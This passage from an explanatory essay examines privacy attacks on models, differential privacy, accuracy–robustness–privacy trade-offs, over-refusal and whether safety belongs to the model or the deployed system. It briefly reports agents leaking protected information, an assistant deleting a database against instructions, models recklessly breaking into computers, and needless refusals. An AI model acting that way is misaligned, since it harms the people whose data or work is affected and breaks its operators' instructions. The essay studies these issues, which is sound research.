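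Researchers usually score these attacks by the probability that a record from the training data looks more familiar to the model than one from outside it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect attack would score 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models to run one of the strongest known attacks. Under typical training conditions, it scored below 0.7. When they trained a small model on half as much data but went through it twice, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74. They found no correlation between the texts this attack exposed and the texts a model would repeat, so an auditor has to test for both.

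An attack's average score can hide a high risk to a few patients. If an attack is perfect against 10 patients in 10,000 and no better than guessing against the rest, its average score is 0.5005, when guessing alone would score 0.5. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, therefore measured the risk to each patient. For each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and compared models that had seen a patient's records with models that had not. On average, the attacks did little better than guessing, but they could identify some patients almost perfectly.

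Larger models were riskier. In a collection of skin images, the share of patients with a score of at least 0.95 rose from zero with the smallest model to one in ten with a much larger one, which was also better at diagnosis. Patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes, were also overrepresented, appearing more than twice as often as expected among the most exposed 1% of emergency-department records.

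An attacker must already have some of the record, so *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) assesses the danger by how much the attacker needs to know. That requirement protects many patients, but some remained identifiable when the attacker had only basic details such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

### Working out who someone is

A model can also expose people whose data it never trained on. Suppose that in a city of 500,000, one resident in 5,000 repairs church organs and one in 100 keeps bees. If the two are unrelated, an anonymous writer who mentions doing both is probably the only person who fits. A patient investigator could always have identified the writer this way, but the effort was rarely worthwhile.

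In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI has cut the cost of identifying people from their anonymous posts. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, summarised each user's posts, and removed names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 users (67%) and misidentified 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

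People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so the 67% probably overstates the danger to careful users. The researchers also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after partly removing identifying details. They checked the results by hand and concluded that the agent had identified nine of the scientists and got two wrong.

### Agents that pass on too much

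An agent that handles someone's email and documents can leak private information just by being thorough. In one test from *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate to send to the hiring manager. The agent finds the candidate's background check among the files and includes sensitive details from it. The recruiter is entitled to read the background check, but the hiring manager doesn't need those details.

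They gave 12 agents 936 such tasks in simulated versions of programs like Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. Every agent completed at least 93% of the tasks. The share of tasks in which an agent also sent protected information to the wrong person ranged from 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, to 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. When each agent repeated every task five times, the share with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

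These rates don't apply to ordinary office work, because the researchers wrote instructions that invite oversharing, such as a request for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. The differences between kinds of information are more informative. On average, agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 17.1% of credit-card details. They seem to recognise sensitive information more readily by its format than by its context. A hotel booking looks harmless, for example, but sharing it could harm a woman who is leaving her husband if he receives it.

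Leaks also vary with the recipient. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, found more leaks in messages to superiors than to subordinates, and generally fewer in messages to people outside the company.

### Differential privacy

Suppose the clinic wants to know how many patients have sold their tablets. It asks each patient to toss a coin in secret. On heads, the patient answers truthfully. On tails, the patient tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A seller says yes with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4, so no single answer proves that a patient sold tablets. The clinic can still estimate the total, because the expected share of yes answers is 25% plus half the share of sellers. If 30% of the answers are yes, about 10% of patients have sold tablets.

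Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, turns this idea into a general guarantee. The privacy researcher Ted, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, explains it in plain words: the output must be "basically the same" if one person's data change. Formally, a random process *M*, such as training a model, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

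for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one person's data can make any result. In the clinic's survey, a yes is three times as likely from a seller, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1, with δ at zero.

The formula limits what an observer can learn. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that a certain woman is or is not in the data, and then sees a result. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that she is in the data is

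P(result if in) / [P(result if in) + P(result if out)]

With δ at zero, the result is at most e^ε times as likely if she is in the data, so this probability cannot exceed

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1.1 the limit is 75%, the figure Ted gives. An observer who starts with other odds can multiply them by at most e^ε.

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 1% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
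| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% | 91% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 96% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A company that advertises differential privacy without stating ε promises very little. The mathematics doesn't determine which value of ε is low enough. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* calls choosing that value a policy decision, much like deciding which risk is acceptable.

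Delta (δ) allows rare results to exceed the limit set by ε. *The privacy loss random variable* warns that calling δ "the probability that something goes wrong" is a simplification. In practice, these results often leak only slightly more than ε allows, but the formula also permits much larger leaks. For example, publishing the whole record of one patient picked at random from 100,000 would satisfy the formula with ε at zero and δ at 1 in 100,000. Careful engineers therefore set δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

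To train a model with this guarantee, engineers limit how much each record can change the model at every step and add random noise. NIST warns that this can reduce accuracy, especially when data are sparse. A guarantee that covers each record gives weaker protection to a person with several records. If a patient has five heart tracings in the data and each has a guarantee of ε = 1, the patient's guarantee is ε = 5, which raises the limit from 73% to 99.3%.

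### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what the results of a computation reveal about one person's data. It doesn't necessarily protect the stored data, as the US government's official guide explains (Near, Darais and colleagues, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, 2025). A thief who copies a clinic's database gets the original records, however much noise the engineers added when training a model on them.

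Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about groups. If a study shows that people who take two particular medicines often develop kidney disease, an insurer can raise the premium of anyone who takes both. A patient who refused to join the study pays the same increase as one who took part, so the privacy guarantee, which limits only the harm that comes from taking part, holds for both.

The guarantee also doesn't cover information that a system receives after training. An agent can forward a background check it has just read, and a search agent can identify an organ repairer from public posts.

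### The case for counting privacy as safety

Disclosure of personal information can lead to harms that safety engineers have always counted. Lermen and colleagues mention a stalker who uses an AI agent to find a victim's anonymous account. A criminal who knows which bank a pensioner uses and when her husband died can write a much more convincing scam. Patients who fear exposure may stop seeking treatment. If a leak led 2% of a clinic's 1,000 patients with HIV to stop renewing their tablets, 20 people would go without medicine.

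Memorisation can harm a patient even when nobody learns anything about them from the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose healthy heart tracings are in a model's training data. Years later she has a heart attack. Because the model has partly memorised her as healthy, it gives the heart attack a lower probability than it otherwise would, and a doctor may miss it.

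They tested this on four large sets of patient records. As in the study of membership inference, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, but compared the models' predictions on records from later visits. Most differences in prediction were small, though a few exceeded 70 percentage points, and some appeared more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. When patients returned with a condition that was new to them, models trained on their old records were significantly more likely to miss it.

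The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, and the experiment simulated using these models without doctors, who might have caught the errors. But the setting is realistic, since Germany's breast-screening programme uses an AI model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens. Differential privacy for each patient almost eliminated the effect, so in this case a privacy technique also improved safety.

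The broadest argument for including privacy in safety is that a breach of privacy is itself a harm, even if it leads to no further harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count such breaches among the harms that AI safety covers. On their definition, a woman whose father learns of her pregnancy through such a breach has been harmed even if he is kind about it.

### The case for keeping it separate

Privacy is also a right, and somebody can infringe it without causing the damage that safety assessors mainly look for. Austria's postal company used an algorithm to infer people's political sympathies from social and demographic data. It linked one man to a party he disliked, and he sued for €1,000, although the company had not shared the inference with anyone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that breaking the GDPR does not by itself entitle a person to compensation. Claimants must also show damage,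 though it need not be serious.

Privacy also has its own regulators. In Europe, they can order a company to stop using data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover without proving that anyone suffered a loss. If a safety team treated privacy as one item on its list, it might decide matters that the law assigns to someone else.

The most serious worry about treating privacy as part of safety is that people would weigh it like any other risk and override it whenever the benefits were larger. Suppose a hospital could earn £2 million, which would buy a scanner that saves lives, by letting an advertising firm study a million records without asking the patients. Analysts expect 100 patients to suffer damage worth £5,000 each, or £500,000 in total. If the hospital only compares the sums, it will accept the deal. But the patients object that nobody asked them, and paying the hospital more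 would not answer that objection.

Those who count privacy as part of safety can reply that judging acceptable risk was never only a matter of calculation. Patients already have a say when a safety team asks Habli's question, "acceptable risk to whom". Data protection law also involves weighing interests, since the GDPR lets organisations use some data without consent if their legitimate interests outweigh the person's. This reply only partly succeeds, because a safety team can choose whether to ask patients unless they have a right to be asked. The case for separation is therefore a good reason to keep privacy law and its regulators independent of safety assessments, but not a reason for safety engineers to ignore disclosures that could hurt someone.

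### Where the two sides would act differently

Suppose an office agent leaks 1,000 people's food preferences and 20 people's social security numbers in a month. A safety team might assign a severity of 0.01 to each leaked preference and 1 to each leaked social security number. The total severity is then 10 for the preferences and 20 for the social security numbers, so the team fixes the social security leaks first and may decide to tolerate the rest. A privacy officer could agree with that order but could not disregard the other 1,000 people. Some preferences, such as a request for halal meals, also reveal a person's religion, which has special protection under the GDPR.

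A safety team and a privacy officer would disagree more sharply about an inference that nobody has used. If the clinic's assistant has marked 300 patients as probable heavy drinkers in a log that no one reads, the expected harm is close to zero, and the safety team could reasonably deal with the marks later. The privacy officer would immediately ask what right the clinic had to make the inference, and would delete the marks if it had none.

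The privacy officer is more likely to miss the problem in the case of Alice's heart attack, because the hospital removed the names from its training data, nobody has disclosed anything, and the model's average accuracy is good. Only someone looking for missed diagnoses would find it. Protecting patients like Alice might then require a list of everyone whose records trained the model, so that doctors know when to distrust it. Such a list would reveal the same information that an attacker seeks through membership inference.

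## Where the components support each other and where they conflict

Some components improve together, as when correcting the clinic's dose table makes its assistant more accurate and protects patients. Others conflict, as patients' health and privacy can, and the size of a conflict often depends on how engineers train the model. Researchers have measured several pairs of components, and the results fit neither the view that conflicts are rare nor the view that every gain makes something else worse. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a common assumption close to the first view, that progress in general ability is a "rising tide that lifts all boats".

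### Accuracy and adversarial robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that accuracy can conflict with robustness to deliberate attacks, however much training data there is. The proof needs only a task with two possible answers, such as telling from a photograph whether a tablet contains 5 mg or 10 mg. Suppose a program has one strong clue, the number stamped on the tablet, which it reads correctly 90% of the time, and 100 weak clues, such as slight differences in shade. Each weak clue is a measurement that averages 0.2 for one kind of tablet and −0.2 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Alone, each weak clue is right only about 58% of the time.

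Averaging the 100 weak clues leaves the shift of 0.2 unchanged but cuts the noise to a tenth of its size. If *z* is a random number from the standard bell curve, the average points to the right answer with probability

P(0.2 + 0.1*z* > 0) = P(*z* > −2) = 97.7%

An attacker who can move each measurement by 0.4 turns the shift of 0.2 into −0.2:

P(−0.2 + 0.1*z* > 0) = P(*z* > 2) = 2.3%

The program records the stamp as +1 or −1, so a change of 0.4 can't change its sign. A program that reads only the stamp is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

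A program that combines the clues still faces the conflict. Out of 1,000 photographs, the stamp points to the wrong answer in 100. A program with 97.7% accuracy makes only 23 errors, so it must follow the weak clues over the stamp in at least 77 of those 100. The attacker can make the weak clues contradict the stamp in the other 900 too. The program can't tell these from photographs with a misleading stamp, so it follows the weak clues at the same rate and gets at least 693 of the 900 wrong. It also gets the original 100 wrong, because the attacker has reversed the weak clues there and every clue now points to the wrong answer. At most 207 of the 1,000 answers are right, or about 21%.

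In general, if the strong clue is right with probability *p* and the program's ordinary error rate is δ, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Here that is 2.3% × 0.9/0.1, or about 21%. More photographs would not help, because the conflict comes from the clues themselves.

Real models also showed a conflict between accuracy and resistance to attack. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered pictures, raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 46.6% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.0% to 87.3%. A model trained to resist changes only a quarter as large had an ordinary accuracy of 93.7%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 models that classify photographs and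 found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack.

The proof by Tsipras and colleagues shows that a conflict between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable for real pictures. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that in several standard collections, pictures of different things differ too much for an attacker's permitted changes to turn one into another, so a program could in principle be both accurate and robust on them. In the same year Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues attributed part of the conflict to limited data and reduced it with extra unlabelled pictures. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had used much more data and computing power to reach about 94% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74% under attack, both well above the figures for Song and colleagues' robust model. But the best ordinary models score over 99%, so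 robust models are still less accurate, and they also take more computing power.

Adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues saw this with handwritten digits, where the altered pictures served as extra examples. The benefit shrank as they added real examples, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy.

How well accuracy predicts robustness also depends on what a model has to withstand. Ren and colleagues compared 63 image models trained to resist attacks, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. Ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on natural but difficult photographs, and −0.42 with accuracy under deliberate attack. A clinic can therefore mostly deal with blurred photographs by buying a more accurate model, but it needs a separate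 test for forged ones.

### Privacy and accuracy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. At each training step, engineers compute how each example would change the model's parameters and shrink any change that exceeds a set size, which is called clipping. They then add the changes together and add random noise.

Clipping reduces accuracy because unusual examples tend to have the largest pulls, and the model often has the most to learn from them. The noise interferes most with learning rare facts. Suppose no pull can exceed 1 and the noise typically shifts the total by 10. If 1,000 records show that a common medicine causes dizziness, their pulls can add up to 1,000, and the noise hardly matters. If only two records show the same for a rare medicine, their pulls add up to 2 at most, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. Some loss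 of this kind is unavoidable, because a model that learned reliably from two records would reveal something about those two patients.

Engineers add the noise only once per step, so they can reduce the damage by combining more examples in each step. Google did this for the billion-parameter language model described in *VaultGemma* (2025), training it for 100,000 steps with an average of about 518,000 passages in each. The model has a privacy guarantee of ε = 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Google's researchers prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, while every ordinary Gemma model they compared had memorised some text.

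The guarantee is weaker for repeated text. Google's training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee for seven copies of a passage together would weaken to ε = 14.

Google compared the model with Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, and with a somewhat larger version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
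| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-E (easier school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Google concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design, because VaultGemma used an older training recipe. The gap is widest in general knowledge, as one would expect if noise mainly erases rare facts.

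Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private training makes models invent facts more often. This is more dangerous than if the models simply left out what they hadn't learned. They asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 50.4% of Gemma 3's claims were correct, compared with 39.5% for VaultGemma, which was trained privately. GPT-2, which was released before any of the Wikipedia articles existed, scored 39.1%. Private training probably increases invention partly because the noise it adds spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

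They also taught GPT-2 a set of invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary countries, in 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them. The experiment used a small model and only 30 facts, so these thresholds won't carry over directly to a commercial system. But they suggest that a clinic shouldn't expect a privately trained model to learn a side effect that only a few of its patients reported.

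Differential privacy reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results for a small Llama model after further training with differential privacy at ε = 3. The model's accuracy at sorting news by topic was 75%, compared with 90% without differential privacy. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another was 46%, compared with 80%. Loosening the privacy guarantee to ε = 8 recovered only about two percentage points on each task.

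A clinic could limit the loss by starting with a model trained on public text without differential privacy, then using differential privacy only when training it further on its own patients' records. When Ramesh and colleagues trained an older model further in this way, it kept the knowledge it already had. This would protect the clinic's patients, but Google's researchers warn that it would not protect people whose details were in the public text.

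Privacy techniques can also prevent errors, as differential privacy did with the missed diagnoses that memorisation had caused.

### Robustness and privacy

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer for a training picture and for slightly altered copies of it. Each training picture therefore influences more of the model's behaviour, which makes it easier to tell whether a picture was in the training data. Song and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with membership inference attacks. The attacker was right 57.4% of the time with the ordinary model and 75.7% with the adversarially trained one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so adversarial training made the attacker's margin over guessing about 3.5 times as large. On a collection of faces, the margin was up to 4.5 times as large.

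In one exception, three training methods that provide a mathematical guarantee of robustness did not increase the leak from models trained on pictures of clothing. But these models also fitted their training pictures poorly, so they contained little information about the pictures that could leak.

*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with a stricter measure, the share of training pictures an attacker can identify while wrongly naming only 1 in 1,000 pictures not used in training. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the attacker identified 34% of the ordinary model's training pictures and 69% when the model had standard adversarial training. A newer form of adversarial training produced a model that was more robust than the standard one and leaked less. Accuracy under attack rose from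 16.9% to 23.9%, and the share of identified pictures fell to 40%, still above the ordinary model's 34%.

Adding differential privacy to adversarial training to protect the training data can make a model much less accurate. *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) found that the combination cut ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81% to 39% and accuracy under attack from 36% to 24%. Much of the loss came from typical pictures that were at little risk. The paper's own method instead discourages the model from treating a few difficult pictures, which it tends to memorise, very differently from the rest. This reduced the share of identified pictures from 20% to 12% and lowered each kind of accuracy by only about one percentage point. Unlike differential privacy, the method doesn't guarantee any protection against future attacks.

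These percentages may exaggerate the danger. Both Li and colleagues and Luo and Li used the same attack, LiRA. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA was less effective against models trained to avoid overconfidence, and that its positive results were less reliable when few of the records checked had been in the training data.

Some attackers try to reconstruct recognisable faces from a facial-recognition model. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, studied several defences against this and found that they worked by making models rely on details that people can't see. Attackers can easily manipulate those details, so the models became less robust. Some other defences had seemed to protect privacy without this loss of robustness. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in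 *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, adapted the attack to those defences and found that much of their apparent privacy disappeared. Researchers don't yet know whether a practical defence can prevent reconstruction without making a model less robust.

### Protection from harm and usefulness

Developers try to make models refuse dangerous requests, but these are rare, so even a good filter refuses many harmless requests for each dangerous one. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a filter refuses 95% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It refuses 95 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

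Making a filter stricter would prevent more harm but also cause more needless refusals. In 2024 Justin Cui and colleagues tested models with toxic requests and with harmless ones that only sounded dangerous. Models that refused more of the toxic requests usually refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A better filter can reduce both errors. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that new filters had cut the success rate of jailbreaks in its tests from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. The filters also increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24%.

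Recent rates of needless caution vary widely by task. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts at the harmless questions in Humanity's First Exam, while about 9% of all requests to Doctronic's AI in Utah ended in a referral that physicians considered overly cautious. The higher rate may still be more sensible, since a wrong prescription renewal can do a patient much more harm than a needless referral, which usually only wastes some time.

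Usefulness and privacy can also conflict in AI agents. Qi and colleagues note that more memory can make an agent more effective but may expose more personal information. *TRAP* (2026), a test of agents that handle private documents, found that models which disclosed less also tended to complete fewer tasks correctly. Some of this protection was accidental, because models leaked less when they misread images of documents. Yet the office agents that Guo and colleagues tested completed nearly all their tasks and still differed greatly in how often they leaked information, so a buyer doesn't always have to give up usefulness for privacy.

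### General ability and safety scores

If more capable models scored better on every safety test, a developer could make a model safer just by making it larger. Ren and colleagues looked for this pattern in 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability into one score, then calculated that score's rank correlation with the results of many safety tests, all scored so that higher meant safer.

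| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with general ability |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising what is morally acceptable (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving the kind of answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
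| Not just repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests largely tracked general ability, which makes these tests easy to use for safetywashing, or presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. Choosing a different measure of the same property can change the result. Among language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with a measure of calibration alone. A model's Brier score may therefore improve only because the model knows more, even if it is no better at judging its own confidence.

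A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that knows more about drug interactions, for example, may give safer advice. Ren and colleagues argue that such problems are likely to shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should concentrate on the ones that persist or get worse. The negative correlations show why better average scores don't make AI safer overall, since knowledge that helps a doctor treat an infection can also help a terrorist spread one.

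These correlations describe models from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend measuring them again whenever training methods change. Newer results also suggest that a more capable model isn't always safer. In Artificial Analysis's tests in late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked above Gemini 4 Argon in overall ability but was far more likely to guess when it didn't know an answer.

### Choosing after the measurements

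NIST says that measurements can reveal a trade-off and its size, but "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The answer depends on the values at stake in each setting, and NIST wants decision-makers to decide openly and give good reasons.

European law leaves much of this judgement to the company that provides a system, because the AI Act sets no figures for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act also doesn't specify what part accuracy should play in measuring the other two. A provider that gives up three percentage points of accuracy to resist more attacks therefore can't use the Act to check whether that is an acceptable trade-off.

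Imagine that the clinic is choosing between four versions of its assistant, all of them trained on its patients' records. It handles 120,000 renewals a year, and its engineers estimate these results:

| Version | Wrong doses a year | Patients an attacker could identify in the training data | Needless referrals a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's model, with ordinary training | 30 | 40 | 1,500 |
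| New model, with ordinary training | 12 | 40 | 1,200 |
| New model, with differential privacy | 60 | 1 | 1,200 |
| The private model, with all rare medicines sent to a doctor | 12 | 1 | 7,200 |

The measurements rule out last year's model, since the new model with ordinary training is at least as good in every column. They don't rank the other three. The clinic could set a limit of 20 wrong doses a year, which would exclude the private model without referrals, but someone would have to justify that limit.

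Each remaining choice also burdens different people. Ordinary training puts at risk patients who would suffer if a neighbour or employer learned that they had been treated. Differential privacy alone mainly burdens patients who take rare medicines, because the model gets those doses wrong. Referring rare-medicine cases to a doctor protects both groups but adds 6,000 needless referrals. At five minutes each, these would take 500 hours of doctors' time a year, and other patients would wait longer.

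If the clinic can spare the 500 hours, the last version is the easiest to defend, because a few minutes of a doctor's time are easier to replace than a patient's health or a secret. If it can't, patients may run out of tablets while they wait, and the clinic has to count that harm too. Either way, it should show the table to patients from all the affected groups before it decides, and publish its reasons afterwards.

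## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the system in use

Suppose two services renew prescriptions with the same AI model, which gets the dose wrong in 1 of every 1,000 test cases. A chain of clinics uses it only for medicines like hay-fever tablets, for which 1 wrong dose in 100 does serious harm, and its pharmacists catch nine of every ten wrong doses. A website uses it to sell insulin and blood thinners, for which 1 wrong dose in 20 does serious harm, and posts them without any further check. For every million renewals:

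clinics: 1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 serious harm

website: 1,000 × 1/20 = 50 serious harms

If the acceptable limit is two serious harms, the clinics' system is safe and the website's is not, even though the model scores 99.9% in both. The website would still cause five serious harms if it hired equally good pharmacists. To meet the limit by changing only the model, the website would need one that made 25 times fewer errors.

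Some researchers hold that only a system in use can be safe or unsafe. Others reply that some models would be dangerous in almost any system.

### Laptops, aeroplanes and care homes

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where people will use it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2025), in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, compares AI to a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe in itself because its safety depends on what its owner does with it. He therefore prefers the term "responsible AI" to "AI safety".

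Ng accepts that aeroplanes are different, since a badly built one can crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. Some AI failures seem more like such a crash, as when the Replit assistant deleted a database against its instructions. Even a laptop can be built unsafely, with a battery that catches fire. Ng's comparison works well for deliberate misuse, but poorly for faults that a careful user can't avoid.

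*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes a broader argument from systems engineering, building on Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. Engineers can check a model's reliability by itself, but safety depends on how the model, the people and the organisation work together. For example, weather models sometimes give airlines wrong forecasts, but flights remain safe because pilots get live measurements and know how to handle sudden changes. Dobbe also objects to definitions of an AI system that include filters and interfaces but leave out the users. An investigator using such a definition at the website might recommend a better filter but not consider hiring a pharmacist.

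A component's good record in one system can be misleading in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner and told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues regard good benchmark scores as necessary for responsible design, but not as proof of safety.

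The same AI system can pose different risks in different settings and so need different precautions. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a humanoid robot used in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so engineers have to limit the force it can use. In the factory, it mainly endangers maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

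### What a request does not reveal

Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument is that a request to a model often doesn't reveal whether someone will use the answer for harm. A phishing email, for example, tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. Its text may be only a reminder that a project is due tomorrow and the details are in the attached file. The model that writes the email is never given the attachment, so to reliably refuse to write phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write any emails.

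Better training would not help a model tell honest requests from dishonest ones when the requests are identical. Suppose 100,000 people ask for the same email about a deadline, and 20 of them are fraudsters. A model that refuses a random 30% of these requests will stop about six fraudsters and turn away about 29,994 honest people.

The argument also applies to false news. Someone who wants to mislead voters can ask a model for accurate summaries of real articles, then add a misleading headline. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, at the point where an attacker uses its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

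Their exceptions are requests for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about who has consented. A developer can still make the model refuse all requests for nude images, because this inconveniences far fewer people than refusing all emails.

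The argument is weaker when a model handles more of the task. An AI agent that writes the email and also builds the fake bank page has enough information to recognise the fraud, although a careful criminal could give each job to a different agent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also look for patterns across requests. An account that requests 300 urgent emails to strangers in an afternoon is suspicious even if each email looks harmless on its own. This monitoring belongs to the company's system, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the company can't monitor people who download the model and run it themselves.

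### What travels with the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers can't recall published weights or ensure that every user installs later corrections. A developer deciding whether to publish therefore can't rely on the safeguards around the model, and has to consider what the model could do after someone removes them.

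Changes to the model itself can remain after someone downloads it. The same report describes research in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times as effective as later defences at stopping people from retraining a model for harm. Such filtering may also remove useful knowledge. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

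Narayanan and Kapoor would judge published weights by their marginal risk, which is the risk the weights add to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. In 2024 they considered this risk low for automatically finding software weaknesses but substantial for making non-consensual sexual images. The judgement about software needs regular review, because AI models broke into real organisations' computers during tests in 2026. Small increases in risk can also compound, so ten releases that each raise the chance of a serious attack by 5% would together raise it by 63%.

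Both the clinics and the website also inherit faults in the model, such as those caused by somebody poisoning its training data. The clinics' pharmacists will catch most of the resulting errors, but the two services didn't cause the fault and may be unable to repair it. The developer can also change the model without consulting the services that use it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this with aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification.

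Assessing safety only for systems in a known setting is even harder with agents, because their owners often can't say in advance where the agents will act. A company may ask an agent to arrange a conference, which may then involve dealing with hotels, payment systems and websites that nobody at the company has heard of. A tendency to ignore restrictions would be dangerous in most of those places. Anthropic found such recklessness in the models that broke into real systems, and a developer can look for it without knowing where customers will use an agent.

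If a model occasionally gives a wrong dose, the danger depends mainly on the service around it. But a model that would break into computers is unsuitable for almost any service that gives it internet access. Calling such a model unsafe is reasonable shorthand for saying that hardly anyone could build a safe system with it. However, a model that passes every test can still be part of a dangerous system.

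### European law and developers' own tests

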